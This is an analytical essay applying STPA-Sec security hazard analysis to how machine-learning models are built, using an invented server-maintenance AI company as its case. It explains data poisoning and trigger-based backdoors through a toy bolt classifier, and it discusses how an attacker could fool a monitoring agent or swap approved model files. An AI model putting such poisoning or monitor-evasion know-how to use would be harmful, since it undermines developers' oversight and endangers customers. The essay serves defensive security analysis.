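# Security hazard analysis of the machine-learning development pipeline with STPA-Sec

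## Hazard analysis by control structure, and how a model is built

STPA-Sec is a method for working out how an attack on a system could lead to serious harm, and which conditions the system must enforce to prevent it. It grew out of STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which engineers use to prevent accidents in aircraft, cars, medical devices and power plants. Both methods treat harm as a failure of control, in which some person, program or organisation was supposed to keep the system within limits and did not. The process of building a machine-learning model is also such a system, in which people and programs collect data, train a model on it, test the result and release it. An attacker who interferes with one of these steps can change what the model does months later, when it is used by people who never saw the training data.

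### Losses as failures of control

Analysts use older hazard analysis techniques to find parts that might break. In fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories developed in 1961 for the Minuteman missile, the analyst starts from an unwanted event and works down to the combinations of failed components that could produce it. This works well for valves and relays but poorly for software, because programs do not wear out. When a program does something dangerous, it is usually following instructions that somebody got wrong at the start.

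The standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. According to *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), the legs unfolded during the descent as planned, and the vibration set off the touchdown sensors in the footpads. The computer treated the signal as a landing and shut down the descent engines, as its specification required. The craft was still 40 metres up, according to the STPA handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), and it fell. It was lost even though every component worked as its designers had specified.

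Nancy Leveson of MIT proposed an accident model that covers such cases, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, a loss results from inadequate control, meaning that the system failed to enforce some constraint on its own behaviour, such as keeping the engines on until the craft is on the ground. This can happen because a part breaks, a requirement is wrong, or two working parts interact badly.

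The basic unit of the model is a loop in which a controller issues control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback about it. The controller may be a person, a team, a program or an organisation. It uses the feedback to form a process model, which is what it currently takes to be true of the process. This model may be a person's belief or a few variables stored in a program. In the lander's computer, one wrong value, "on the ground", was enough to cause the accident.

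Thomas also gives four conditions for control, taken from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a means of acting on the process, a means of observing it, and a model of its state and how that state can change. Thomas marks all four as potential targets for an adversary, who can, for example, corrupt the observations without breaking any component.

### The four steps of STPA

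A train's automatic doors are a system small enough to analyse in full. Thomas (2012) uses them as an example in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, and the example fits the four steps of the later handbook with little change.

Step one names the losses and the hazards. A loss is any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable: here, that someone falls out of the train, that a closing door hits someone, or that people are trapped inside during an emergency. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. Security writers also call it a vulnerability. The doors have three:

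- H-1: the doors close on a person in the doorway.
- H-2: the doors are open while the train is moving or away from a platform.
- H-3: people cannot get out in an emergency.

Analysts distinguish hazards from losses because designers control only part of what leads to a loss. For example, a train door that opens while the train is moving hurts passengers only if they are leaning on it. The designer can keep the door shut while the train moves but cannot control where passengers lean.

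The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what constrains what, with control actions pointing down and feedback pointing up. In the small structure for the train doors, a door controller sends "open" and "close" commands to the doors, and sensors send back the state of the doors and the doorway. The controller also needs to know whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform and whether there is an emergency. Larger structures have many levels, and a controller at one level is often the controlled process of the level above. An arrow means only that a command or a reading can travel that way, and Leveson and Thomas warn against assuming that a command will be obeyed.

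In step three, the analyst asks how each control action could lead to a hazard. An unsafe control action (UCA) can take four forms, and the table gives examples of each for the train.

| Command | Withheld | Given | Mistimed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Controller does not open the doors for an evacuation (H-3) | Controller opens the doors while the train is moving (H-2) | Controller opens the doors too late in an emergency (H-3) | Controller stops opening the doors too soon in an emergency (H-3) |
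| Close | Controller does not close the doors before departure (H-2) | Controller closes the doors while someone is in the doorway (H-1) | Controller closes the doors before passengers have finished boarding (H-1) | Controller stops closing the doors before they are fully shut (H-2) |

Each entry names a controller, a type, a command, a context and a hazard. The context is needed because whether "open the doors" is safe depends on what the train is doing. It must describe the true state of affairs, even if the controller believes something else. Thomas considers one further candidate, doors that stay shut at a routine stop, and rejects it because it leads to none of the three hazards. It would have been included if the railway had listed inconvenience among its losses, since the table's entries depend on the losses chosen in step one.

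The analyst inverts a UCA to get a constraint, called a security constraint in a security analysis. For example, the controller must not open the doors while the train is moving. The analyst must write down a UCA even if a safeguard against it already exists, because STPA assumes the worst case, in which the safeguard does not work.

Step four identifies loss scenarios, which explain how the hazards could occur. In some scenarios, the controller issues an unsafe command. For example, a door controller might close the doors on a passenger because its process model wrongly shows the doorway as clear. The model could be wrong because a sensor failed, because a reading arrived late or corrupted, or because the designers never put a sensor there. In other scenarios, the controller issues the right command but it isn't carried out correctly, as when it orders the doors open in an evacuation and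 a dead motor leaves them shut. The doors could also open without a command.

### What STPA-Sec adds

*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) presented STPA-Sec as a way to shift security analysis from threats to the structure that lets a system become vulnerable. The analyst identifies the losses, hazards, control structure and UCAs as in STPA, and only in step four also asks whether someone could cause a scenario on purpose. The handbook applies this question to three places in the control loop, since an adversary might plant a flaw in the controller's decision rules, tamper with the feedback, or interfere with a command on its way to the controlled process. In the train example, a doorway sensor can read "clear" because its lens is dirty or because someone has tampered with it, and either cause leads to the same command and the same injury.

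Intent does make "worst-case conditions" a more serious concern. In accident analysis, these conditions arise by chance and may never occur, but an attacker can wait for them or create them.

The originators of STPA-Sec argue that security analysis should start from the system's states, which defenders can control, rather than from attackers. Conventional analysis starts with who the attackers are, what they want and how they would get in. Defenders have little information about any of this and almost no influence over it, and a defence built against one kind of attacker may do nothing against another. There are fewer system states to consider, the defenders designed them, and a constraint that keeps the system out of a bad state holds whether the cause is a foreign intelligence service, a disgruntled employee or a typing error. On this view, the aim of security is to keep the essential service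 running, and guarding the network is one tactic among several.

The argument looks strong for train doors, where there are three hazards but many ways to tamper with a sensor. The analyst still needs knowledge of attackers in step four, to recognise which feedback someone could forge. When the originators made the argument, they had promising case studies but no finished comparison with conventional security teams.

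They also acknowledge that no list of causes produced this way can be proved complete, because no formal model exists of a whole system and how people will operate it. This is compatible with the handbook's claim that the four types of UCA are "provably complete", because that claim covers only the headings of the table. An analyst can still miss entries under a heading or scenarios behind an entry. Working top down helps, because a reviewer can trace each scenario back to a UCA and a hazard and notice where nothing has been written. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way of writing scenarios, partly to help reviewers find these gaps.

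### Stuxnet and false feedback

STPA-Sec's originators use Stuxnet as their example of an attack as a control problem. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, was malware that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In their account, an automated controller registered the centrifuges as spinning more slowly than they were. It ordered more speed when they were already at their maximum, which damaged the equipment. Like the Mars lander's computer, the controller applied its rules correctly to false information, but this time an attacker had supplied that information deliberately.

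Nourian and Madnick (2014), in *A Systems Theoretic Approach to the Security Threats in Cyber Physical Systems*, examined the case with CAST, the STAMP technique for analysing losses that have already happened. They too treat false feedback as one of the main problems. Fake results reached the supervisory software, the operators could not see what was happening to the centrifuges, and the plant's design included no step to verify or authenticate the reports. They identify as a separate threat that the machines carried out commands from the malware rather than from an operator.

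That addition matters because Stuxnet's code only partly fits the simple story. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two attack routines. The better-known one manipulated rotor speed, while an earlier and far more complex one tried to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges. The earlier routine took over the industrial controller and let the legitimate program run only when the attack code allowed it. The attackers did not need to deceive the controller because they had taken its place. In STPA's terms, the process obeyed a command that the legitimate controller never issued. The founding example therefore illustrates false feedback well but is an incomplete account of Stuxnet, and an analysis that looked only for deceived controllers would have missed the pressure attack. Langner also cautions that the actual damage is unclear because nobody knows how many controllers Stuxnet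 infected.

### The stages of building a model

STPA does not require the controlled process to be a machine. In March 2025 the engineering body SAE International published its *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025). *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (Vernacchia, 2025), written by the chair of the task force, describes it as the first STPA standard meant for every industry, developed over five years by people from more than 47 companies. The standard covers system security engineering, and one of its examples is Google Maps, where the controlled process is a virtual map and so consists purely of data. A training set or a file of model weights is a controlled process of the same kind.

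A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Nobody writes them by hand. A training program shows the model examples and nudges the weights, over and over, in whatever direction reduces the error. For examples $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with correct answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$, it looks for weights $\theta$ that make

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

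small, where $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's answer and $\ell$ measures how wrong it is. Every example pulls on the weights. No term in the sum records who supplied it.

Developers first collect data by copying text and images from the web, buying collections from suppliers, and keeping records from their own products. They then filter the data and remove duplicates. Some of the data needs labels, the correct answers $y_i$, which come from paid workers, customers or another model.

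Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive round of training, and it uses a very large general corpus. At this stage a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text. The correct answer is already in the corpus, so no one has to label the data. Few organisations pretrain large models. Many others start from pretrained weights that they download from a model hub, a public site that distributes model files.

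Further training then shapes the general model for use, and practitioners call all of it post-training. In supervised fine-tuning the developers show the model worked examples of good responses and train it to imitate them. Preference training uses comparisons: a person, or another model, sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one. A common approach fits a reward model $r$ to these choices, assuming that response $a$ beats response $b$ with probability

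$$P(a \succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

and then adjusts the main model towards responses that score highly under $r$. Other methods train on the comparisons directly.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scored attempts. Preference training often uses it, and developers also apply it to tasks that a program can check. For example, the model tries to fix a piece of software, a program runs the tests, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. The model produces the examples, and developers supply the task and the scoring program. An error in the scoring program therefore harms training as a wrong label does in other methods.

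Evaluation comes next, though teams test throughout. They run the model on examples held back from training and on tests of skill, safety and security, and someone decides whether the results are good enough. An approved version goes into the model registry, the organisation's internal store. Deployment connects the registered model to users, and often to tools such as a web browser or a company's files. Records of its use may then be added to the next round of data.

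### Poisoning and backdoors

*STPA-SEC for AI* (2026), a slide deck from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), includes poisoned training data among the attack surfaces that traditional cyber-physical systems did not have. Poisoning means deliberately changing training data, labels or feedback to change the trained model. A toy classifier with invented numbers shows what poisoning can do.

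Suppose a factory photographs its bolts and trains a model on 10,000 labelled pictures to call each bolt "sound" or "cracked". The model is right on 97 per cent of 1,000 pictures held back for testing. Someone with access to the labels then marks a few thousand cracked bolts as sound. The retrained model misses cracks everywhere, so its test score drops and the factory's staff notice the problem.

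A more careful attacker leaves the existing pictures alone and adds a hundred new ones of cracked bolts lying next to a green dot, all labelled "sound". The model learns from these that a cracked bolt is unsound unless the dot is there. This planted behaviour is called a backdoor, or trojan, and it appears only when a chosen trigger, here the dot, is present in the input. In a language model, the trigger could be a phrase or a situation, such as a particular kind of task.

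The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. If the factory photographs 200 cracked bolts beside a green dot and the model passes 190 of them, the ASR is 95 per cent. The test has to use only cracked bolts, because the model would pass sound bolts even without the attack, which would inflate the figure. The result also has to be compared with that of an unpoisoned model. If that model wrongly passes 6 of the same 200 bolts, about 3 of the 95 percentage points are not due to the attack.

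Poisoning the training data is one way to plant a backdoor, but either can occur without the other. Mislabelling the bolts poisoned the data but did not create a backdoor. An attacker who can edit the weights or the training program can plant a backdoor without changing the data.

The backdoored model still scores 97 per cent on the original 1,000 test pictures, none of which contains a green dot. Leveson and Thomas describe the same problem in an aircraft's brakes, where a wheel that locks in a skid has stopped turning, so its sensor correctly reads zero while the aircraft is still moving down the runway. The factory's test score is also accurate, but it measures only how the model treats bolts without the dot, and the person who signs off the release takes it to cover all bolts.

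## Drawing the development pipeline as a control structure

Several people and programs make decisions that shape the model, ending with the person who signs off the factory's release. Before working out how an attacker might manipulate these decisions, an analyst has to draw a diagram showing who or what makes each one, what it acts on and what information the decision-maker can see.

Engineers usually draw a development pipeline as a flow chart. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a guide from the open-source security group OpenSSF, arranges nine stages in a loop that runs from planning and data engineering through testing and deployment to monitoring, and starts again when new data arrive. The guide assigns roles and threats to each stage. A product security engineer appears at all nine, and supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with something the developers take from outside,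 appear at every stage except monitoring. This makes a good checklist, but a threat listed at eight of nine stages is hard to locate. A control structure also has to show whether the security engineer could stop a training job and whether they would ever see a reason to, which a flow chart doesn't show.

### What earlier analyses drew

Few STPA analyses have included development in the control structure. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) searched for papers that combined STPA, or the accident model behind it, with machine learning or autonomous systems, and narrowed 144 hits to 31. All 31 modelled the system in operation, and by the review's classification only two also modelled its development. Both concerned self-driving vehicles and were among the five papers that covered security as well as safety, but these numbers are too small to be evidence that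 security analysts are more likely to model development. A case study at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) also modelled a system in use, an AI decision-support tool, with its users, data flows, models and feedback.

Qi and colleagues think this habit works for conventional components but not for learned ones. Records of a conventional component's failures in use are normally enough to find the cause. A learned component may fail because of its training data, architecture or training process, which nobody can see by watching it run.

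DeepSTPA extends STPA with control loops for four stages: data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. Its case study is an automatic emergency brake controlled by a neural network trained with reinforcement learning. The network learns in a simulator, so the first stage consists of preparing a simulated environment. A developer writes the driving scenarios and the reward function, which scores the network's behaviour. For training, a developer chooses the network's architecture and training settings. Evaluators then test the trained network, and it is deployed in a vehicle, where the ordinary STPA diagram applies.

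These loops let an analyst trace a fault backwards from operation into development. If the brake's controller fails to give the correct signal, which is the unsafe control action in operation, a conventional analysis would look for causes in the vehicle. An analyst using DeepSTPA can also trace the failure to a developer who left a secondary goal out of the reward function or chose the wrong training settings. Qi and colleagues treat both as honest mistakes, but someone with access to the reward function could leave out the same goal on purpose, and the vehicle would behave the same way.

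I would not copy the diagram unchanged for security work, however.

 

A solid arrow in the diagram can stand for a command, a message or a transfer of data, although transferring a file doesn't constrain anyone. Analysts can deliberately follow data, as *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2021) does, but they then need another way to show who is in charge. The entries are also terse. "Incomplete reward function design", for example, gives no context. A fuller entry might read, "The developer gives the training run a reward function with no penalty for needless braking, when the vehicle will drive in dense traffic."

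DeepSTPA also analyses the layers of the network. One of its unsafe control actions is a gap between the network's estimate of an action's value and the true value. That gap describes the state of the trained network and isn't issued by any controller, so it belongs among the causes of an unsafe action. The extra detail also has drawbacks, as Qi and colleagues rate their method as slower, costlier and more complex than plain STPA.

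Parada's MIT graduate thesis, *A Systems Theory Approach to Cybersecuring a Supervised Machine Learning System* (2023), applied STPA-Sec to supervised learning, which trains models on labelled examples. Parada takes a systems approach, studying how the parts of the system interact, because a model may have millions or billions of parameters and people struggle to explain why it produced a particular output. The thesis offers recommendations for supervised learning in general rather than for one product.

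*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) contains the most detailed drawings of development. It covers three systems: a linear regression model that warns Dutch doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning program that sets insulin doses in an artificial pancreas, and text-to-image models that artists use for storyboards. For the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. For the image models, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. The study produced nine control diagrams, three for each system, and a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

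Rismani and colleagues drew the boundaries of their diagrams around processes such as data collection, model development and use. They avoided a narrow boundary around the model because the developers they consulted had little view of what a model learns internally and little control over it. DeepSTPA does nearly the opposite by analyzing the model's layers. For securing development, PHASE's process boundaries look better, since a security constraint needs somebody who can enforce it, such as a developer who can refuse a dataset.

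PHASE is also stricter about arrows. Only control actions and feedback run vertically, while material passed between collaborators runs sideways as an input or output. This makes missing feedback easy to spot. In the text-to-image case, an analyst responsible for ethical and safety questions gives requirements to a product manager, who passes them to the data scientists, but the analyst gets no feedback from the data scientists. Rismani and colleagues take this as a hint that the training data lack quality control, and suggest that the company may need an approval step. They found a similar gap between the people who build a model and the people who made its dataset, who often belong to another group and did their work at another time.

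Rismani and colleagues also find that components change roles. The sepsis alert is meant to support a decision that the doctor controls, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on the alert, it constrains the doctor and becomes the controller. The insulin program is a controlled process while researchers develop it and a controller once it sets doses. An analyst who gives each component one fixed role will miss these changes. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that this flexibility means two analysts may draw the same system differently, and a careless one can leave out an inconvenient team. They recommend that several people do the analysis and compare their lists.

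In *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance*, Crombie and Byrne (2023) divided a system at their employer, the Aerospace Corporation, into smaller pieces. The system searches managers' weekly reports for problems shared by several customers. Developers train an open-source language model further on labelled reports so that it can pick out paragraphs with bad news. A second language model compares these paragraphs and flags those that are at least 65 per cent similar between customers, for a person to review.

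Crombie and Byrne wrote a constraint for each hazard, asked what could enforce it, and drew that control loop. They identified 13 control structures this way. In the structure for model tuning, the developer is the controller, the tuning criteria are the control action, and the training results are the feedback. The system's required false-positive rate is the developer's decision rule, and the process model holds the rate achieved so far.

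One of the eight hazards is a backdoor in the open-source model that affects the results. The constraint is a security scan of the model and security monitoring of the system, and a cybersecurity requirement on acquiring and using models enforces it. The tuning loop could not enforce this constraint, because a backdoor that stays inactive until triggered may not change the false-positive rate. However, the constraint calls for a security scan without stating the condition the scan should secure. A scan for malicious code in a model file does not examine the behavior encoded in the weights, so an analyst would do better to state the condition first and then determine which checks can establish it.

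Their analysis also produced 86 loss scenarios in which no controller issues an unsafe command. In 23 the command is not executed, in 33 it is executed improperly, and 30 concern the controlled process itself. Similar scenarios can arise in development, such as when an engineer orders a training run on an approved dataset and the run reads a different one.

### A company that trains a server agent

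An invented company illustrates how these ideas apply across the whole pipeline. It sells an AI agent that maintains customers' servers. The agent reads a request or an alert, runs a command at the server's command line, and uses the output to choose the next one. It installs updates, restarts failed services and clears full disks, often with administrator privileges.

The company is too small to pretrain a language model, so it imports open weights, which anyone can download, from a model hub. It trains them further on technical documentation, public code and records of past maintenance jobs. It buys preference data from a supplier whose paid annotators compare pairs of responses. It also runs reinforcement learning on practice servers, where a scoring program checks whether the agent fixed the fault. A finished version goes into the company's model registry and from there to customers.

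Rismani and colleagues suggest about four to six losses and two to six hazards as a workable start. The company's managers settle on four losses:

- L-1: damage to a customer's server or the data on it.
- L-2: theft of a customer's data or passwords.
- L-3: theft of the company's own data, weights or passwords, or damage to its machines.
- L-4: loss of the maintenance service that customers depend on.

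The hazards are states of the system that the company can do something about:

- H-1: the agent's model contains behaviour that would harm a customer in some circumstances (L-1, L-2).
- H-2: an outsider's code is running in the company's development environment, or an outsider has access to it (L-1, L-2, L-3).
- H-3: a harmful version stays in use after the company has reason to withdraw it (L-1, L-2).
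- H-4: customers' servers go without maintenance that the agent should be doing (L-2, L-4).

H-1 covers a model that has not yet harmed anyone. In the worst case, it reaches customers and the circumstances in which it causes harm arise, perhaps because an attacker creates them. H-2 can lead to losses for customers as well as the company, since an intruder in the development environment could alter the next version of the agent. H-4 is included because an over-cautious company could otherwise avoid the other three hazards by switching the agent off. An unmaintained server also misses security updates, so H-4 can lead to theft as well as loss of service.

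In outline, the control structure has four levels:

```
                 Company management
     policies, deadlines  ↓   ↑  reports
       Staff, data supplier and annotators
            CA-1 to CA-6  ↓   ↑  samples, scores, logs
  Data, weights, training runs, registry, deployed agent
       command-line input ↓   ↑  command output
                 Customers' servers
```

This diagram leaves out the publisher of the open weights because the company can decline to import a model but cannot tell the publisher how to train one. The weights therefore enter from the side as an input. The data supplier is inside the boundary because the company can set conditions in its contract with the supplier.

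### The six control actions

Six control actions (CAs) account for most of the control between the second level and the third. The last column of the table gives the belief each controller acts on, which may be false.

| Control action | Controller | Controlled process | Feedback | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA-1: admit a data source | Data lead | Training corpus | Samples, filter statistics, the source's description | The source is genuine and its content is suitable |
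| CA-2: issue a label or preference | Supplier's annotator | Preference dataset | Spot checks, agreement with other annotators | The chosen response is the better and safer one |
| CA-3: import weights | Model engineer | Store of base models | Hub page, file scan, benchmark scores | The file comes from the named publisher and matches its description |
| CA-4: launch a training job | Training engineer or scheduling program | Training run | Error and reward curves, job logs | The run uses approved data, weights and code |
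| CA-5: promote a version | Release manager | Model registry | Evaluation report | The version will behave in use as it did in tests |
| CA-6: deploy or roll back | Operations engineer | Agents on customers' servers | Command logs, error rates, complaints | The intended version is running and works normally |

When the data lead who performs CA-1 approves a source, such as a documentation site, the corpus takes in thousands of pages that the lead never reads. Shukla, Parada and Pearlson (2021), in *Cybersecurity Management of AI Systems*, held 20 interviews at 15 organisations with participants including managers, developers and security specialists. They concluded that data arrive too fast and in too large a volume for managers to track each item, which makes it easier to slip in malicious data. OpenSSF describes a data engineer who often lacks the means to check a dataset's integrity, detect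 tampering or trace its origin. It also describes a data governance analyst who has little view of where data go once they enter the pipeline, but omits this analyst from its list of roles by stage. With so little feedback, the data lead's process model consists largely of the source's reputation.

Annotators' preferences (CA-2) are a control action, because each choice changes the reward model and, through it, the agent. The control structure therefore shows them as a downward arrow, even though practitioners call them "human feedback". Feedback to the annotators would be information about what the agent learned from their choices, and annotators at this company receive none. They see two lists of commands and pick one without running either.

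The company is also two steps away from the annotators. It controls the supplier through a contract and written guidelines, and the supplier controls the annotators through instructions and pay. The supplier returns a file of finished comparisons and a figure for how often the annotators agreed. The company cannot tell from that figure whether they agreed because the answers were right, because flawed guidelines caused them all to make the same mistakes, or because several accounts belonged to one person. The supplier might know, but that helps the company only if the contract requires the supplier to report it.

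For CA-3, the model engineer has the hub's description of the weights, some scores and the result of a file scan, but no record of how the publisher trained the model. Shukla and colleagues found that developers rarely start from scratch and do not always know how others trained the models they reuse. One interviewee worried about this, asking how anyone could know that nobody had manipulated a downloaded model. The action affects two hazards, because the weights may contain harmful behaviour (H-1) and their file may contain code that runs when an engineer opens it (H-2).

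CA-4 combines a dataset, a set of weights, code and, in reinforcement learning, a scoring program into a training job. The engineer usually picks these by name and assumes that each name still refers to what the team approved. During the run, the engineer watches the error fall and the reward rise. These curves are good evidence that the training program is working, but poisoned examples can reduce the error as smoothly as clean ones.

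The controller here can be a program rather than a person. OpenSSF includes a stage called continuous training, in which the arrival of new data automatically triggers retraining, validation and redeployment. A scheduling program then launches the job, and its process model may record only that new data have arrived and that the last run has finished. If the designers left out the data's origin, the scheduler will launch the job wherever the data came from. The engineer or the scheduler controls the training program, which in turn controls the weights, adjusting them after each batch of examples.

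For CA-5, the release manager relies on the evaluation team's report as the main feedback about the finished model. Management sits above both and can weaken this loop indirectly by setting a launch date. Rismani and colleagues describe such a scenario in the text-to-image case, where the analyst has no time to review the dataset and pass on safety requirements before the product launches. At the server company, the equivalent is a release manager who promotes a version with only half a report because a customer is waiting.

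CA-6 covers both release and withdrawal, which depend on knowing which version runs where. The operations engineer also needs to know which earlier version is safe. If harmful data entered the corpus a year ago, the last three versions may all have been trained on it, in which case rolling back by one version would not remove its influence. The records that could identify a safe version come from CA-1 and CA-4, where different people made the decisions months earlier. Rismani and colleagues found this gap between the teams that make datasets and the teams that build models, and here it extends across the whole pipeline.

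Once deployed, the agent itself becomes a controller, with commands as its control actions and the server's output as its feedback. Customers' losses happen at this lowest level of the diagram, where none of the company's staff is acting. Records of the agent's work then travel back up and may enter the next training corpus through CA-1, so anybody who can write to the logs on a customer's server has a possible route into the corpus.

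### AI agents inside the pipeline

AI agents can also write the code that the pipeline runs and monitor training runs for problems, so an analyst has to include them in the control structure.

Suppose the server company uses two such agents, both from an outside provider. A coding agent writes the data filters, training scripts and scoring programs, and an engineer approves each change. A monitoring agent watches training runs overnight, writes a morning summary and may stop a run that seems broken. The agents change who carries out CA-4, what code the training run executes and what the training engineer sees, but they don't add a seventh control action to the table.

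The monitoring agent appears in two places in the diagram. It is part of the feedback path when it writes a summary, and a mistake there leaves the engineer with a false process model. It is also a controller when it stops a run, so a mistake there affects the run directly. An analyst could not use a good record of spotting broken runs to judge how reliable either function is against an attacker, who would try to make a sabotaged run look normal.

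The coding agent's place in the control structure depends on how the engineer reviews its changes. An engineer who reads each change and sometimes rejects one is in control. If there are too many changes to read and the engineer approves them all, the agent is in control in practice, like a sepsis alert that doctors must obey. None of the PHASE case studies involved an agentic system, so this extends their finding to an untested case. An analyst could check who is in control by counting how many changes the engineer has rejected or sent back and measuring how long each review took.

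The coding agent and the monitoring agent both depend on their provider, which can change their behaviour by updating the underlying model. The company may see only a new version number. The provider therefore belongs above both agents in the control structure. Before drawing the two agents as independent checks on each other, an analyst should find out whether they run on the same model.

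## How an attack appears as an unsafe control action

The server company's release manager decides which versions of the agent enter the model registry. This decision, CA-5, turns a candidate version into the agent's model, so any harmful behaviour in the candidate becomes hazard H-1. To get a bad version to customers, an attacker can deceive the manager, use the manager's account, or swap the file after the manager has approved a good version. An analyst who stops at the table of unsafe control actions will miss the swap.

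### Promotion under the four types

The table takes promotion through the four UCA types, with "wrong duration" split into its two forms.

| UCA | Controller | Type | Control action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | Release manager | Withheld | Promote a version | The version fixes harmful behaviour that the company has found in the current one | H-3 |
| UCA-2 | Release manager | Given | Promote a version | The version contains a backdoor | H-1 |
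| UCA-3 | Release manager | Given too early | Promote a version | The evaluation team has not finished testing the version | H-1 |
| UCA-4 | Release manager | Kept up too long | Promote a version | The company has learned that an attacker poisoned the version's training data | H-3 |
| UCA-5 | Release manager | Stopped too soon | Promote a version | The version is sound and the company has nothing to replace it with | H-4 |

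Leveson and Thomas apply the duration type only to actions that last for some time. In the table, promotion is an approval that stands until the manager withdraws it, even though it looks like a single click. If the registry had separate commands to promote and revoke, the analyst would leave the duration type blank for both. UCA-4 would then become a revocation given too late, and UCA-5 a revocation given too early.

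An attacker can exploit UCA-5, even though it may look like harmless caution. Someone who convinces the company that its only working version contains a backdoor can stop the maintenance service without touching the model.

Promotion may also carry settings, such as the agent's privileges on a customer's server. Leveson and Thomas tell the analyst to consider, for actions with settings, values that are too low, too high or in the wrong direction. A version that is safe with read-only access might be dangerous with administrator privileges. A promotion in the wrong direction would replace the current version with an older one that still has a known flaw.

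Inverting the five entries gives five security constraints (SCs):

- SC-1: The release manager must promote a version that fixes known harmful behaviour within a set time.
- SC-2: The release manager must not promote a version that contains a backdoor.
- SC-3: The release manager must not promote a version before the evaluation team has finished testing it.
- SC-4: The release manager must withdraw approval within a set time of learning that an attacker poisoned a version's training data.
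- SC-5: The release manager must not withdraw approval from a sound version until a replacement is ready.

Some of these constraints conflict. An attacker who publicises a flaw in the current version pressures the manager to release a fix quickly, as SC-1 requires, and a hurried manager may break SC-3. The company therefore has to decide in advance how much testing an urgent fix needs.

Release software can enforce SC-3 by blocking promotion until the test results are in. SC-2 is harder to enforce because the manager relies on a report about the weights, and a backdoored model can get a good report, as the factory's bolt classifier did. The analyst still records SC-2, then uses step four to look for conditions that somebody can check.

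### Where an attack enters the loop

Attacks on promotion can enter the control loop at five points.

| Entry point | Example | Is there a UCA? |
|---|---|---|
| False feedback | Someone edits the test results, and the manager promotes a backdoored version | Yes |
| Hijacked controller or stolen credential | An intruder promotes a backdoored version from the manager's account | Depends on the diagram |
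| Unsafe input from another controller | A forged order from management persuades the manager to skip the remaining tests | Yes |
| Correct action carried out wrongly | The manager promotes the tested file, but the registry records a different one | No |
| Controlled process altered from outside | An intruder overwrites an approved version in the registry | No |

An attacker can also corrupt feedback without forging a reading. In Leveson and Thomas's aircraft example, an adversary might delay the wheel-speed signal, block it or cut the sensor's power. In the machine-learning pipeline, an attacker could hold back a bad test result until after the launch, delete it, or shut down the machine that runs the tests. These attacks succeed only if the manager treats a missing result as a pass, so the company can defeat them by treating it as a failure.

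False confidence can also arise without tampering, if the tests never include the backdoor's trigger. Promoting the model is then unsafe even though every component in the loop works properly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also describes this possibility for AI systems.

How an attack with a stolen credential appears in the analysis depends on whether the box labelled "release manager" represents the account or the person. If it represents the account, the controller has promoted a backdoored version, and UCA-2 covers the attack. If it represents the person, the controller did nothing, and the registry executed a command that no legitimate controller issued, as happened in Stuxnet's pressure attack. Drawing the person is more useful because it leads to a constraint that the registry must verify who issued each command. That check would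 not stop a bribed manager, who is a hijacked controller under either drawing. To guard against one, the company would need to require a second person's approval.

The analyst normally records an unsafe order from another controller, such as management ordering an early release, as that controller's UCA and examines it separately. If the order is forged, management has no UCA to record, because it did not issue the order. Crombie and Byrne allow for this in their list of 21 ways a control loop can go wrong, noting that the other controller may be an adversary. The analyst then has to ask how the release manager can tell a real order from a forged one.

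Leveson and Thomas warn against listing isolated causes such as "stolen password", because losses often require several causes together. The forged order, for example, works only if the manager can skip tests and has no way to confirm the order.

### Scenarios with no unsafe control action

In the last two rows of the table, the release manager correctly approves a version that is sound and fully tested. An attacker then swaps the file, so customers receive a backdoored agent even though the promotion was safe.

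This would still happen if the manager obeyed all five constraints. Preventing it requires two constraints on other parts of the system. The registry must record exactly the file the evaluation team tested, and nobody may alter an approved version in storage. An analyst who listed only UCAs would have no entry to derive either constraint from.

This omission can be large. For the system that searches managers' reports, Crombie and Byrne linked 69 loss scenarios to UCAs, while another 86 involved none. The exact share is uncertain because their breakdown of the 69 adds up to 83, and 39 of those come from applying three stock causes to each of 13 control structures. With either total, a list based only on UCAs would have left out slightly more than half of the scenarios.

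An analyst could avoid the problem by drawing the registry software as a controller. "The registry delivers a file that differs from the tested one" would then be an ordinary UCA. This is legitimate, but an analyst who didn't already suspect the registry might never think to do it.

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, offers a procedure that raises the question every time. The analyst writes four classes of scenario for each UCA. For UCA-2, they are:

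- Class 1, unsafe controller behaviour: the test report correctly shows a backdoor, and the manager promotes the version anyway.
- Class 2, inadequate feedback: the version contains a backdoor, and the report doesn't show it.
- Class 3, unsafe control path: the manager doesn't promote the backdoored version, but the registry receives a command to promote it.
- Class 4, unsafe process behaviour: the registry receives no such command, but the backdoored version becomes the approved one anyway.

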